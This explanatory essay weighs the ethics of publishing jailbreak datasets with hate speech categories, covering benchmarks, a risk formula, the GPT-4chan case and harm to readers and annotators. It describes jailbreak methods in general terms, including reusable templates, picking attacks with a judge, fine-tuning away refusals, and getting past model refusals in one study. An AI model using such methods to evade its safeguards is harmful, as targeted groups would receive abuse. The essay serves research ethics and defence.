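# The ethics of publishing jailbreak datasets that contain hate speech

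## What jailbreak datasets with hate speech categories contain

A jailbreak dataset is a collection of prompts for testing whether a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, will produce content its developer wants it to refuse. Researchers send the prompts to a model, count how often it complies, and use the count to compare models or find weaknesses to fix. Many of these datasets have a hate category, with prompts that ask for text attacking people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexuality.

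A research team that has built a jailbreak dataset containing hate speech can publish all of it, publish some parts and withhold others, or publish only the paper that reports the results. Publishing the data lets other people check the work and test their own models, but it also gives hateful text to anyone who wants it and puts that text in front of the people it attacks. Partial release is an option because a jailbreak dataset usually has several parts, which do not all carry the same risk.

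### Jailbreaks, hate speech and dual use

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them, define jailbreaking as a search problem:

find P ∈ T* such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

G is a harmful goal, such as a request for abuse of a religious group. P is the prompt, and T* is the set of all possible token sequences, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. LLM(P) is the text the model returns, and JUDGE is a function that determines whether this text fulfils the goal. Whether an attack counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on how strict the judge is. Chao and colleagues note that the field has no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

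*HatePRISM* (2025), a comparison of laws, platform policies and research practice, reports that computer scientists widely follow the United Nations' definition of hate speech. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. It lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, and the accompanying text adds other characteristics, including disability and sexual orientation. The definition does not cover attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith.

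"Dual use" comes from export control, where it means goods with both civilian and military applications. That meaning fits few projects in language research. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) instead defines dual use for the field as the malicious reuse of research products, such as code, data or models, whose makers intended no harm. Reuse is malicious when someone applies the product to harm any group in society, particularly marginalised groups. Of the 48 researchers and practitioners who completed a survey on an earlier draft of the definition, 56% agreed with it, but most found it too vague.

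Kaffee and colleagues exclude two things from dual use: unintended secondary harm, such as the gender bias that machine translation picks up from its training data, and work whose primary use is harmful, for which their example is predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Downloading attack prompts to mass-produce racial abuse is a clear case of dual use. But a member of the targeted group who comes across the abuse in an appendix may also be harmed, even though nobody has maliciously reused anything, so dual use is only part of the ethics of publishing such a dataset. The exclusion for harmful primary uses is harder to apply. The primary use of an attack prompt is best read as testing, as long as testers are its main users, though one could argue that making a model misbehave is a harmful use in itself.

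### Four layers

The terms in Chao and colleagues' formula match the parts of a typical dataset. G is the seed prompt, P is the attack prompt, LLM(P) is the model output, and JUDGE is the judge. Some teams publish only one of these parts, but each record in JailbreakBench's attack repository includes the goal, the attack prompt, the model's response and the judge's verdict.

**Seed prompts** are plain harmful requests, mostly a sentence long. In the hate category, they ask for text such as an insulting post about an ethnic group or an argument that some people are inferior. These requests name a target and a kind of text but need not contain abuse themselves. JailbreakBench has only 100 seed prompts in ten categories, one of which is harassment and discrimination. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to detect models that refuse whenever a sensitive word appears. *SORRY-Bench*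 (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of when models refuse, has 440 seed prompts, ten for each of 44 categories, and hate speech generation is one of its four broad domains.

**Attack prompts** are seed prompts that a person or program has rewritten to get past a refusal. Xie and colleagues reworded every seed prompt in 20 ways, which gave them 8,800 more. They meant these to resemble what an ordinary ill-intentioned user might try, and left purpose-built jailbreaking attacks for later work. JailbreakBench collects such purpose-built attacks. Some use a fixed template that works with any request, so a person may be able to reuse an attack prompt from the hate category for something unrelated to hate, or use one from another category to request hate speech.

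**Model outputs** contain most of the hateful writing, because a successful attack on a hate prompt produces the finished post, speech or joke. To build and check their judge, Xie and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of their 440 requests, half of them to reworded versions, and labelled all 7,040 by hand. Models complied in 30.4% of cases, producing roughly 2,100 texts across all categories. The team considered this collection potentially more harmful than the prompts, because insulting responses can distress readers and "bad users" could use the text directly.

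**Judges** are the programs that label outputs as safe or unsafe, together with their instructions and code. They contain little or no hateful text, but in the hate category they have to make difficult distinctions, for instance between a racist tract and an accurate account of what racists believe. Their quality varies widely. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that only matched strings of text agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the best judge, a large open model with a purpose-written prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. A team can release a judge without releasing the outputs that trained it, but outsiders then cannot check it against the same labels.

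### Where these datasets came from

The hate category of a jailbreak dataset draws on two lines of research. The older one studied toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, describes toxicity as covering rude or disrespectful language that may not target any group.

The best-known test set in that line is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and gave the first half to language models to finish. They scored the openings and completions with Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. About 22,000 of the openings were toxic by this measure. Given 25 attempts at a non-toxic opening,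 each of the five models tested had a 44% to 60% chance of producing toxic text at least once, compared with 82% to 90% for a toxic opening.

Developers adopted the set to report on their own systems, as in *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large language model of that name. The paper warned that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem for applications. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that scorers like the one used with the set overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity, and of text in African American English. A test built on such a scorer can therefore penalise a model for writing about the people the test is supposed to protect.

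These early models continued whatever text they received. Developers later trained chat models to follow instructions but refuse some of them, so tests had to measure whether a model complied when it should refuse. From 2023, researchers built jailbreak datasets to test this. Older toxicity tools did not work well for judging the results. When Xie and colleagues used Perspective API to judge compliance, its agreement with human labels was 1.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 81 for a small language model they had trained for the task. Much of that gap is to be expected, since most of their categories have nothing to do with abusive language. But a toxicity score can also miss compliance with requests for hateful content, because it measures how offensive a text is and a model can write a courteous essay in favour of discrimination.

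*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) found 144 open text datasets, released by the end of 2024, for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. Nine dated from 2020 or earlier, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024. Thirteen, all from August 2023 or later, were built to elicit unsafe answers from models that had been trained to respond safely. The smallest of the 144 consists of 40 prompts that test for hate speech. The review covers only datasets publicly available on GitHub or Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how many teams built a dataset but withheld it.

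Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are in English only and ten are in Chinese only. The one with the widest coverage includes 106 languages but relies on machine translation from English. This reliance on English leaves a gap in coverage for most harms. It also affects the content of hate speech prompts, because insults and stereotypes are local, and a translated English prompt mostly tests for the prejudices of English-speaking countries.

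Language models generate a growing share of the entries. Among the datasets released since 2023, 21 of 102 (20.6%) consist entirely of prompts or questions generated by language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5. A synthetic hate prompt is no less insulting to the group it names than one a person wrote, though it does not expose a real person's post, as text taken from the web can. Researchers also reuse older prompts. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, and JailbreakBench drew 45 of its 100 seed prompts from earlier collections. A published hate prompt is therefore likely to appear in other datasets, where the team that published it can no longer correct or withdraw it.

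### A contested category

People agree less about what counts as hate speech than about whether a model should refuse to help build a nerve agent. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, as the United Nations acknowledges, though it does prohibit the narrower category of incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The European Union requires its members to criminalise publicly stirring up violence or hatred on grounds of ethnic or national origin, descent, religion, race or colour, according to the European Commission's *Combating hate speech and hate crime*. That list omits disability and sexuality. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in 2017 that the government may not ban speech because it expresses offensive ideas, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Matal v. Tam*. The man who brought the case had named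 his band after a slur, hoping to defuse the word.

Researchers also disagree on how to define hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets for detecting hate speech and related abuse. Of these, 23 had no definition, 71 used an earlier one and 41 had a new one. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a study of automated moderation, describes the definitions behind several datasets. One codebook excludes men, white people and heterosexuals as targets of hate, while another covers hostility towards anyone because of actual or perceived innate characteristics. The same sentence about men could therefore be labelled as hate in one dataset but not in the other.

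Wang and colleagues think this variety is unavoidable, since every definition reflects the values of whoever wrote it, and they ask researchers to document their assumptions rather than keep looking for a complete definition. That is sound advice for studying hate speech, but it is less helpful for a benchmark, which is meant to compare models on one scale. Even the category's name varies between jailbreak datasets. In Xie and colleagues' overview, HarmBench has "Harassment & Bullying", ALERT has "Hate Speech & Discrimination", HEx-PHI groups hate with harassment and violence, and SimpleSafetyTests has no such category.

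Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) left disputed matters out of *ClearHarm*, a dataset from the research organisation FAR.AI. Its 179 prompts cover only biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. They objected that existing benchmarks include value-laden grey areas where developers may legitimately draw different lines, which makes comparison difficult. They gave graphic violence and sexual content as examples, and also mentioned arguments for extreme political opinions. They did not name hate speech as a grey area, but they excluded it by limiting the dataset to threats "broadly agreed to be harmful".

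They also rejected questions that they called dual-use, meaning requests for information that also has legitimate uses, and gave a hate-related prompt from another dataset as an example. (Kaffee and colleagues use the term more strictly, to mean the malicious reuse of research products.) A narrow scope makes comparisons cleaner, but the test then doesn't measure how a model handles requests for racist abuse. Xie and colleagues instead covered many narrow categories, so that users can ignore those they consider permissible. Benchmarks meant for general use, such as AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, tend to keep a hate category.

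### The people affected

The targeted groups have the most direct stake, since the prompts name them and the outputs attack them. Most of their members will never hear of the dataset. The wider readership includes reviewers, students and engineers who open the files for work. Some of them belong to the targeted groups and may find the material harmful in ways that a general reader does not. Annotators read the outputs one after another to label them. Six of the SORRY-Bench authors did this themselves.

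Authors gain citations and credit when others use their dataset, and they bear responsibility if someone misuses it. Developers may learn of a weakness in time to fix it, or may learn of it at the same time as everyone else. Chao and colleagues shared their attack prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing them. Would-be misusers, from a lone harasser to an organised campaign, may want the finished text or a way to make a model write more of it.

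## How a published dataset can be misused and how much it adds

People who want hateful text can already write it themselves, copy it from a forum or use a language model that does not refuse. Releasing a jailbreak dataset contributes to misuse only if it gives them something better, quicker or more plentiful. The four layers of a dataset differ widely in what they offer.

### Routes to misuse

Seed prompts are the least useful part of a dataset for misuse. Someone who wants to generate abuse about a particular group already knows what to ask for, and a model trained to refuse will usually refuse the published wording as readily as their own. A long list might suggest a target or format they had not considered, but this adds little.

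Publishing attack prompts saves a misuser the work of developing them. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) consider this riskier than publishing outputs, because an attack can be reused for any question, while a stored output does only the harm it contains. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 seed prompts and a judge. Hate, harassment and discrimination are one of its six categories.

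Attack prompts tend to become less useful over time. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe the HackAPrompt competition, in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to make three models disobey their instructions. The researchers warn that the prompts may fail on later versions of the same models, and had already found at least 6,000 that worked only some of the time. Developers can also train models to resist a published attack. Souly and colleagues suspect that this happened with one automated attack, two versions of which worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

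A hateful post that a model wrote in 2024 is as usable today as it was then, and copying it takes no skill and no access to a model. But a dataset contains a limited number of these posts, and platforms can recognise text they have already removed, so the posts are less useful for a long campaign than a working attack prompt.

Outputs can also be misused to train a model. A file that pairs harmful requests with full answers has the same form as the data that developers use to teach a chat model to follow instructions. Someone could use it to weaken a model's refusals or to make a model imitate a style of abuse. Further training can remove refusals. The developer of Dolphin, an open model, removed them from an existing model this way, and Souly and colleagues found that Dolphin often gave high-quality answers to harmful requests.

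An attacker can use a judge to learn which prompts work. Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their judge's score could guide an automated search for better attacks. They had not tested how reliable the score would be when used this way, and they found the risk hard to assess.

Another of their experiments suggests how much selection helps. They tried 37 attack methods on three models and scored the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (specific and convincing). No single method averaged more than 0.74 on any model, but choosing the best method for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. The same judge chose the methods and scored the answers, so its errors probably inflate the gain. People can also see for themselves whether a text is abusive, so in a hate category a judge helps someone who wants a few texts less than someone who wants thousands and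 cannot read them all.

### A formula for added risk

Added risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. It can be written as a product of three terms:

added risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of misusers the release reaches. The chance that a given misuser succeeds is p₁ with the release and p₀ without it, so p₁ − p₀ is the change the release causes. H is the average harm per success.

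The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 people who want a model to write racist abuse find a published dataset. Without it, 30% of them would succeed. The seed prompts give a few of them a better idea of what to ask for, which raises the share to 31%. The attack prompts raise it to 50%. Each success does one unit of harm.

| Invented figures | Seed prompts only | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
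| Misusers reached (N) | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of success without the release (p₀) | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of success with the release (p₁) | 31% | 50% |
| Additional successes | 2 | 40 |
| Harm per success (H) | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Added risk | 2 units | 40 units |

On these figures, the attack prompts add 20 times as much risk as the seed prompts. But the result depends heavily on p₀. If the same people could easily switch to a model that doesn't refuse, 90% of them might succeed without the dataset and 92% with the attack prompts. The attack prompts would then add 4 units of risk instead of 40.

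This second version may be closer to the truth for hate speech. Souly and colleagues note that models without refusals are freely available but less capable than the leading commercial ones. They conclude that attack prompts are dangerous mainly because they unlock the more capable models. That makes sense for a request for help breaking into a computer system, where a weak answer is useless. Writing a short insult takes much less capability, so someone misusing the dataset gains less by getting past a leading model's refusals. The gain is larger for text that has to be persuasive, such as a long article that presents a conspiracy theory about a minority as scholarship.

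Souly and colleagues found that the attacks best at overcoming refusals also tended to make a model's answers worse. This gives less protection against hate speech than against requests for working code, because the code may be unusable, while crude or rambling abuse can still hurt the person who receives it.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because misusers differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 190 of the 200 are novices. The attack prompts raise their chance of success by 20 percentage points, and each success does one unit of harm. The other ten run organised campaigns and already have ways to get what they want, so their chance rises by only two points, but each success does 50 units of harm. The total added harm is 38 + 10 = 48 units. Multiplying the group averages gives about 132, because this assumes that the dataset helps the most harmful misusers almost as much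 as it helps novices. It is therefore safer to apply the formula to each kind of misuser separately.

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review and test of attacks and defences, gives some evidence of how much attack methods add. It compares how often models gave harmful answers to plain requests and to the same requests rewritten by an attack method. Averaged over 16 methods, rewriting raised the rate from 0% to 4.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from 20% to 49.2% for DeepSeek-V3. For Ministral-8B, a small open model, the rate fell from 55.2% to 24.8%, so a misuser of that model would, on average, do better to ask directly. Hong and colleagues attribute such falls to models that answer plain harmful requests but cannot follow the rewritten versions.

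The test used 100 requests from three general benchmarks, half of them chosen because models readily answered them, so these rates are not estimates for a hate category. Hong and colleagues also ran each attack method afresh on the model under test, whereas a person who downloads a dataset gets old prompts, which may do worse. Still, the results vary enough that no single value of p₁ − p₀ holds for a published attack, since the value depends on which model the misuser has and how that model would have responded to a plain request.

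### The argument that the material is already public

Teams that release jailbreak datasets often argue that the material is already public. If people can find the same material just as easily elsewhere, p₁ equals p₀ in the formula and the release adds no risk.

For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose requests that a non-expert with Google could write a top-scoring answer to in under an hour. They rejected prompts whose answers would reveal dangerous and obscure information, and they avoided details of subjects such as child abuse and torture. They wanted other researchers to feel free to publish models' answers, and expected that doing so would add very little harm in a world that already has Google and ChatGPT.

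They defended the prompts themselves in a similar way. Of the 313 prompts, 92 came from earlier collections and 221 were new. The team argued that the new ones reflected material a lay person could find on the web in less than an hour. For most of the dataset, the claim is that anyone could have found or written something similar, which is weaker than claiming it was already public.

The standard works well for instructions, where the danger lies in what the reader learns. In a hate category it excludes almost no requests, because writing a racist insult doesn't take an hour of research. A misuser who wants hateful text in quantity is limited by time and effort, but the standard is applied to each answer separately. A thousand answers that each take a person up to an hour to write can all meet the standard and still represent up to a thousand hours of work.

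Schulhoff and colleagues gave four reasons for publishing HackAPrompt. Many working attacks were already available online, so the dataset introduced no significant new weakness. It contained no content that could cause damage. It would draw attention to the risks of language models, and it would encourage companies to be careful about where they used the models. The researchers expected the dataset to be more useful to defenders than to attackers, and they did not give companies early access to it.

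The second reason comes from the competition's rules, which required participants to make a model produce a fixed, harmless sentence or reveal a hidden key. The organisers chose these goals partly because a computer could check them and partly to avoid generating truly harmful content. A successful entry therefore produced harmless text rather than the abuse that an attack on a hate prompt would have produced.

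Researchers can't make the same claim about a dataset with a hate category, especially one that includes stored outputs. A team could test its attacks with a harmless target sentence, as HackAPrompt did, but it would learn only whether it could control the model, not whether the model would write hate speech. A model trained to refuse racist abuse may still repeat a meaningless phrase.

Even for HackAPrompt, the claim covers only what the prompts contain, not what they could help people produce. Schulhoff and colleagues say that attackers could adapt the techniques to obtain other material, including hateful text, and that people could use the dataset to produce offensive content. Of the 41,596 prompts in the dataset that participants formally submitted, 83.2% achieved their goal.

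The first reason, that attacks were already available, carries over more easily. It is strongest for an exact copy of a well-known prompt and weaker for a new one. But each release adds to the public material that the next team can cite, so each team can truthfully say it added little while the total keeps growing. A team that relies on this argument should compare its dataset with what misusers can easily find at the time, counting only material that works on current models.

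### When scattered prompts become a collection

A published dataset can make attack prompts easier to find and use even if every entry was already online. Without it, a person may have to search papers, code repositories and forums, deal with different file formats and discard duplicates.

JAILBREAKDB, which Hong and colleagues assembled during their review, contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, along with more than a million harmless prompts for comparison. They describe it as the largest public jailbreak dataset and offer it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. One column separates plain harmful requests from those rewritten to get past a refusal, and another gives the source. These labels help researchers study attacks, but they also let someone who wants to misuse the dataset filter out the plain requests in one step.

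The collection is less useful to a misuser than its size suggests. Its 445,752 entries include plain requests, and it has no columns for the model an entry was tried on, whether the entry succeeded, or the type of harm. Someone looking for hate prompts would have to search the text and then find out which prompts still work. A published judge would help with that second step, so a collection and a judge together can add more risk than either would alone, even if different teams released them.

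Souly and colleagues' test of 37 methods supports the worry about collections. Much of the improvement came from having many methods to choose from, and a collection gathers many methods in one place. The objection is weaker for a release that adds only a few prompts to what a large public collection already contains, because that collection has already made prompts easier to find. A team compiling the first large collection therefore has more to justify than one that later adds 100 similar prompts.

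Hong and colleagues also released a separate set of 166,200 records from their experiments, each with the model's answer and the judges' labels. All the records come from the same 100 requests, so they are far less varied than one might expect from their number. Unlike with the prompt collection, someone who wants to misuse the records can use the labels to find answers that an automated judge considered harmful, and the text needs no further work.

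### Hate speech compared with weapons

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, asked six questions about each hazard: how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether it can be reversed, whether the content has lawful uses, whether a lack of information is what holds misusers back, and how sophisticated misusers have to be. For hate speech, the answers are mixed.

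The harm from hate speech ranges from insult to incitement that contributes to violence. Even the worst outcome is hard to trace to one text, whereas a successful biological weapon could kill many people directly. But hate speech can reach a very large audience because text is easy to copy. A campaign can also aim many messages at one person, so the total harm may be much greater than that of any single message.

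The harm from hate speech is only partly reversible. A platform can delete a post, but it can't undo the effect on the people who read it or recall every copy. A published dataset can also be taken down, but copies that others have downloaded remain. Weapons knowledge can't be withdrawn once it is public either, and deaths from a weapon are more irreversible than the harm from hate speech.

Hateful text has many lawful uses. Moderators need examples to train their systems, historians quote propaganda, and teachers discuss it. In the United States, much hateful speech is itself lawful. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent have far fewer legitimate readers, so society loses less by keeping them out of a public file.

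Hate speech and weapons requests differ most clearly in how much useful information a model could add. Someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon may lack technical knowledge, and an accurate answer from a model could remove one of several obstacles. Someone who wants to insult an ethnic group already knows how, so releasing a hate category adds almost nothing to the chance of success for a single message. It adds more where the obstacle is labour, for example when a person wants hundreds of different messages, fluent text in a language they don't speak or a respectable tone they can't produce themselves.

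Misusing hateful text also takes very little skill. A lone harasser can do harm with a copied paragraph, while someone with instructions for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill. More people could therefore misuse hate speech, which partly offsets the smaller harm from each successful misuse.

In the formula, hate speech has many misusers, a small change in their chance of success and limited harm each time, while weapons have few misusers, a tiny change and enormous harm. If a release raises the chance of success for ten would-be weapon makers by one in a thousand, and a success does a million times as much harm as one abusive text, the added risk is 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units, compared with 40 in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a weapons answer can be too dangerous to publish even if it would hardly ever help anyone.

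As far as misuse is concerned, this supports a less strict standard for seed prompts and outputs in the hate category than for those in the weapons category. It does not support the same leniency for attack prompts, because a general template from the hate category may also work for questions about weapons. A team that assesses such a prompt by its category will underestimate the risk. It needs to consider the most harmful request the prompt works for.

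### Evidence of actual reuse

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released a language model called GPT-4chan. It is the best-known case of someone using a published collection of hateful text to build a tool that produces more. Kilcher trained an existing open model, GPT-J, on posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where racist and antisemitic abuse is common. The posts came from a research archive that Papasavva and colleagues published in 2020, which held about 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million threads, covering nearly three and a half years.

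Kilcher then used the model to run bots on the same board without telling its users. By his own account, the bots made around 15,000 posts in one day. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which later blocked downloads.

The case confirms that one person can train a model on a research dataset and use it to post abusive text in large quantities. It is also relevant to the "already public" argument. Every post in the archive was once public on 4chan, but the site deletes old threads. Other sites keep copies, so Kilcher might have managed without the archive, but its release saved him the work of collecting and preparing the text. Nobody can say whether he would have gone ahead without it.

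Kilcher's case is limited evidence about jailbreak datasets. The archive he used contained posts by people, with no attack prompts or judge, and was far larger than the output files of most jailbreak datasets. A few thousand stored outputs might be enough to change how readily a model complies, but they would teach it much less about how a community talks. Kilcher's programs also posted to a board already full of similar material, so the harm to readers there may have been smaller than if he had sent the posts to the people they attacked.

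In a more recent study, *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three models propose a harmful use for the datasets, methods or tools in each of 51 papers on language technology. GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-pro all produced detailed proposals, but only after the team got past the models' refusals. Ten of the papers were about ethics, bias and fairness. One proposal repurposed a tool for measuring bias to find prejudice that would escape detection.

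The same three models then rated all the proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. Their average overall scores differed considerably:

| Evaluator | Average overall scores for the three sets of proposals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 to 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 to 4.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.54 to 3.79 |

Scores from the three evaluator models were closest on harmfulness. Gemini-2.5-pro gave lower scores than the other two on feasibility, and GPT-4.1 gave higher ones on soundness. One proposal did not name its dataset. Gemini-2.5-pro and Grok-3 flagged the omission, but GPT-4.1 recorded the name as present. Hashemi and colleagues concluded that assessments of dual-use risk still need human evaluators.

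The disagreement about feasibility is the more serious problem for estimating added risk, since a proposal that cannot work adds no risk, however harmful its aim. Even a reliable feasibility score would not show how much more a misuser could do with the published material than without it. The team also never carried out any of the proposals. Their result shows that a misuser can get help with ideas, including ideas for misusing work intended to reduce prejudice. If a model can find a harmful use even for a fairness tool, the existence of such a use is a poor reason to withhold a dataset. The decision has to depend on how likely the use is and how much the release would contribute to it.

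Nobody appears to have measured how much misuse results from publishing the hate category of a jailbreak dataset. Download counts give an upper limit on direct downloads, but they don't show what people intend to do with the data, and they leave out people who get a copy elsewhere. Tests of attack prompts measure success under laboratory conditions, usually without comparing it to what a misuser would otherwise have done. In 2024, Souly and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, jailbreaks had so far caused only minor damage to the reputation of technology companies. They were judging known cases, and harassment is easy to miss that way because a person who receives an abusive message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whether the sender used a published prompt.

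The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Copied outputs are the easiest form of misuse to study, because researchers could search social media for exact matches with the dataset's text. Reused attack prompts appear mainly in model developers' private logs. Developers could check how often published prompts were submitted after a dataset's release and what kind of content they were used to request.

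## Harm to targeted readers, annotators and researchers

A hate category can also hurt people when nobody misuses it, both while a team is building the dataset and after publication.

### Whom harmful text affects

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) sorts the risks of harmful text by the type of harm, by whether researchers sought the text out, and by whom it affects. (NLP, natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The types include hate speech, negative stereotypes and misinformation. Prompts in a jailbreak dataset's hate category can elicit all three, since a model may answer one prompt with insults and another with invented crime figures about a minority.

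Harmful text is "sought" when researchers set out to study it and "unsought" when they come across it during other work. Sought text is usually more concentrated, but readers can prepare for it. The same prompt can be sought for one person and unsought for another. The team that writes a hate category expects to read hate speech, but an engineer who downloads a general benchmark to test for help with cyberattacks may not. If the collection doesn't label prompts by type of harm, as JAILBREAKDB doesn't, the engineer can't simply filter out the hate prompts.

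Kirk and colleagues identify three groups at risk: people the data represents, people who work with it, and people who read or review research about it. The groups overlap, since a Muslim annotator who labels anti-Muslim text belongs to the first two.

On one view, harmful content is a harm in itself as well as a cause of harm, so a file of abuse can wrong a group even if none of its members ever reads it. That claim is harder to defend for a test prompt than for a forum post, because the researchers who store the prompt are not asserting it or addressing it to anyone. Whether they still wrong the group depends more on how they treat its members in the rest of their work.

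One way to mistreat a targeted group is hyper-visibility, Kirk and colleagues' term for collecting an excess of data that shows a group in a negative light. A hate category does this by design, since the groups it names appear mainly as targets. The opposite problem, hypo-visibility, occurs when a dataset leaves out a group's experiences. Both problems can affect the same people. For example, a small community might appear in only five prompts, all of them requests for abuse. Removing those prompts would end the hyper-visibility, but then the dataset could not be used to test whether models produce abuse about that community. Adding ordinary requests about the same people, like JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, is a better remedy.

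Kirk and colleagues also warn of "dehumanisation-by-datafication", in which researchers treat attacks on people as abstract data and lose sight of how the attacks affect those people's welfare and safety. They consider the risk greater when the researchers don't share the background of the people attacked. Jailbreak research can be criticised on these grounds because researchers record a racist text as a successful attack and count it towards a success rate. But a team can't compare models without counting, and some emotional distance helps annotators get through the work. The criticism is strongest when the abstraction affects decisions, for example when a team publishes thousands of abusive outputs because they were already in the results file.

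### What reading hateful text does to people

Costello, Hawdon and colleagues surveyed a random sample of Americans aged 15 to 36 for *Social Group Identity and Perceptions of Online Hate* (2019). Most found hateful material online very or extremely disturbing. Men and conservatives found it less disturbing than women, moderates and liberals did. The researchers had expected this because right-wing extremists produce much of the material and often target women and non-conservatives. People who had been targets of hate or crime online were more disturbed, as were those who often saw such material. A research team's reaction is therefore a poor guide to how others will respond, especially if nobody on the team has ever been a target.

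Hate speech may also change how bystanders see the people it attacks. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, carried out two national surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. According to The Journalist's Resource (2017), a website that summarises research for reporters, the Polish adults in the first survey rated six hostile statements about Muslims or LGBT people on a seven-point scale of offensiveness. They then said on a four-point scale whether they would accept members of these groups in roles such as neighbour.

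Lower sensitivity to hate speech helped explain the link between exposure and prejudice. Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* describes a proposed mechanism in which repeated exposure weakens people's emotional response to hateful messages, so they see them as less harmful and less of a breach of social norms. Their sympathy for the targets then falls, and prejudice rises. The surveys can't establish this order of events, because prejudiced people may also seek out hateful material or be less bothered by it from the start. The experiment addresses that problem, but it had only 76 participants, so it could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

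Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) report in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* that exposure impairs the processes by which people understand others' pain. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, surveyed 1,060 Polish adults about their sources of news and questioned 628 of them again six months later. Frequent social media users were more prejudiced against Muslims, and considered anti-Muslim hate speech more normal, than people who relied on traditional media. This is only indirect evidence about exposure to hate speech, because social media users also see much else.

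The American and Polish surveys seem to conflict, since people who often saw hate speech were more disturbed by it in the American one but less sensitive to it in the Polish one. One possible explanation is that people from targeted groups see more hate speech because others direct it at them, and do not get used to it as bystanders do, but neither survey settles whether this is true.

Evidence about harm to targeted people comes largely from studies of direct abuse. *Bound in Hatred*, a paper on the psychology of hatred, cites research that links online racial discrimination to higher depression and anxiety in victims. In *Hate and Harm*, Frischlich (2023) explains that an attack on a group can affect members it doesn't name because people's groups are part of their identity, and a positive view of those groups supports their wellbeing and helps them cope with hardship.

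None of these studies measured the effect of reading a hateful example in a paper or data file. Live abuse is aimed at a person, may continue for weeks and may carry a threat. A reader of a paper knows that the authors are not attacking them and can stop reading, although a reviewer or student with a deadline is less free to stop. The findings on depression and anxiety therefore can't be applied to reading a few quoted examples. The finding that past targets are more disturbed by hateful material applies better, because it concerns how people react to the material itself. Desensitisation depends on frequent exposure, so it is more relevant to an annotator than to someone who reads one appendix.

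### Repeated exposure at work

Content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a platform, are the best-studied group with repeated exposure to harmful content. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors. On questionnaires, 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression and 25.9% above that for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Among the 90 who reported an event that counts as trauma under the diagnostic criteria, 47.8% scored above the PTSD cut-off.

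Gauthier and colleagues also compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technology support workers who did not expect to see distressing material. Trained clinicians interviewed both groups.

| Result | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by clinical interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
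| Current mood disorder, by clinical interview | 15.8% | 0% |

The questionnaires gave much higher rates than the interviews. In the interviews, only one moderator met the criteria for current PTSD, and three had a current mood disorder. The moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's, a very large difference, but the moderators' average score was still only 5.6 out of 80. These results support concern about moderators' health but not the claim that a quarter of them have PTSD.

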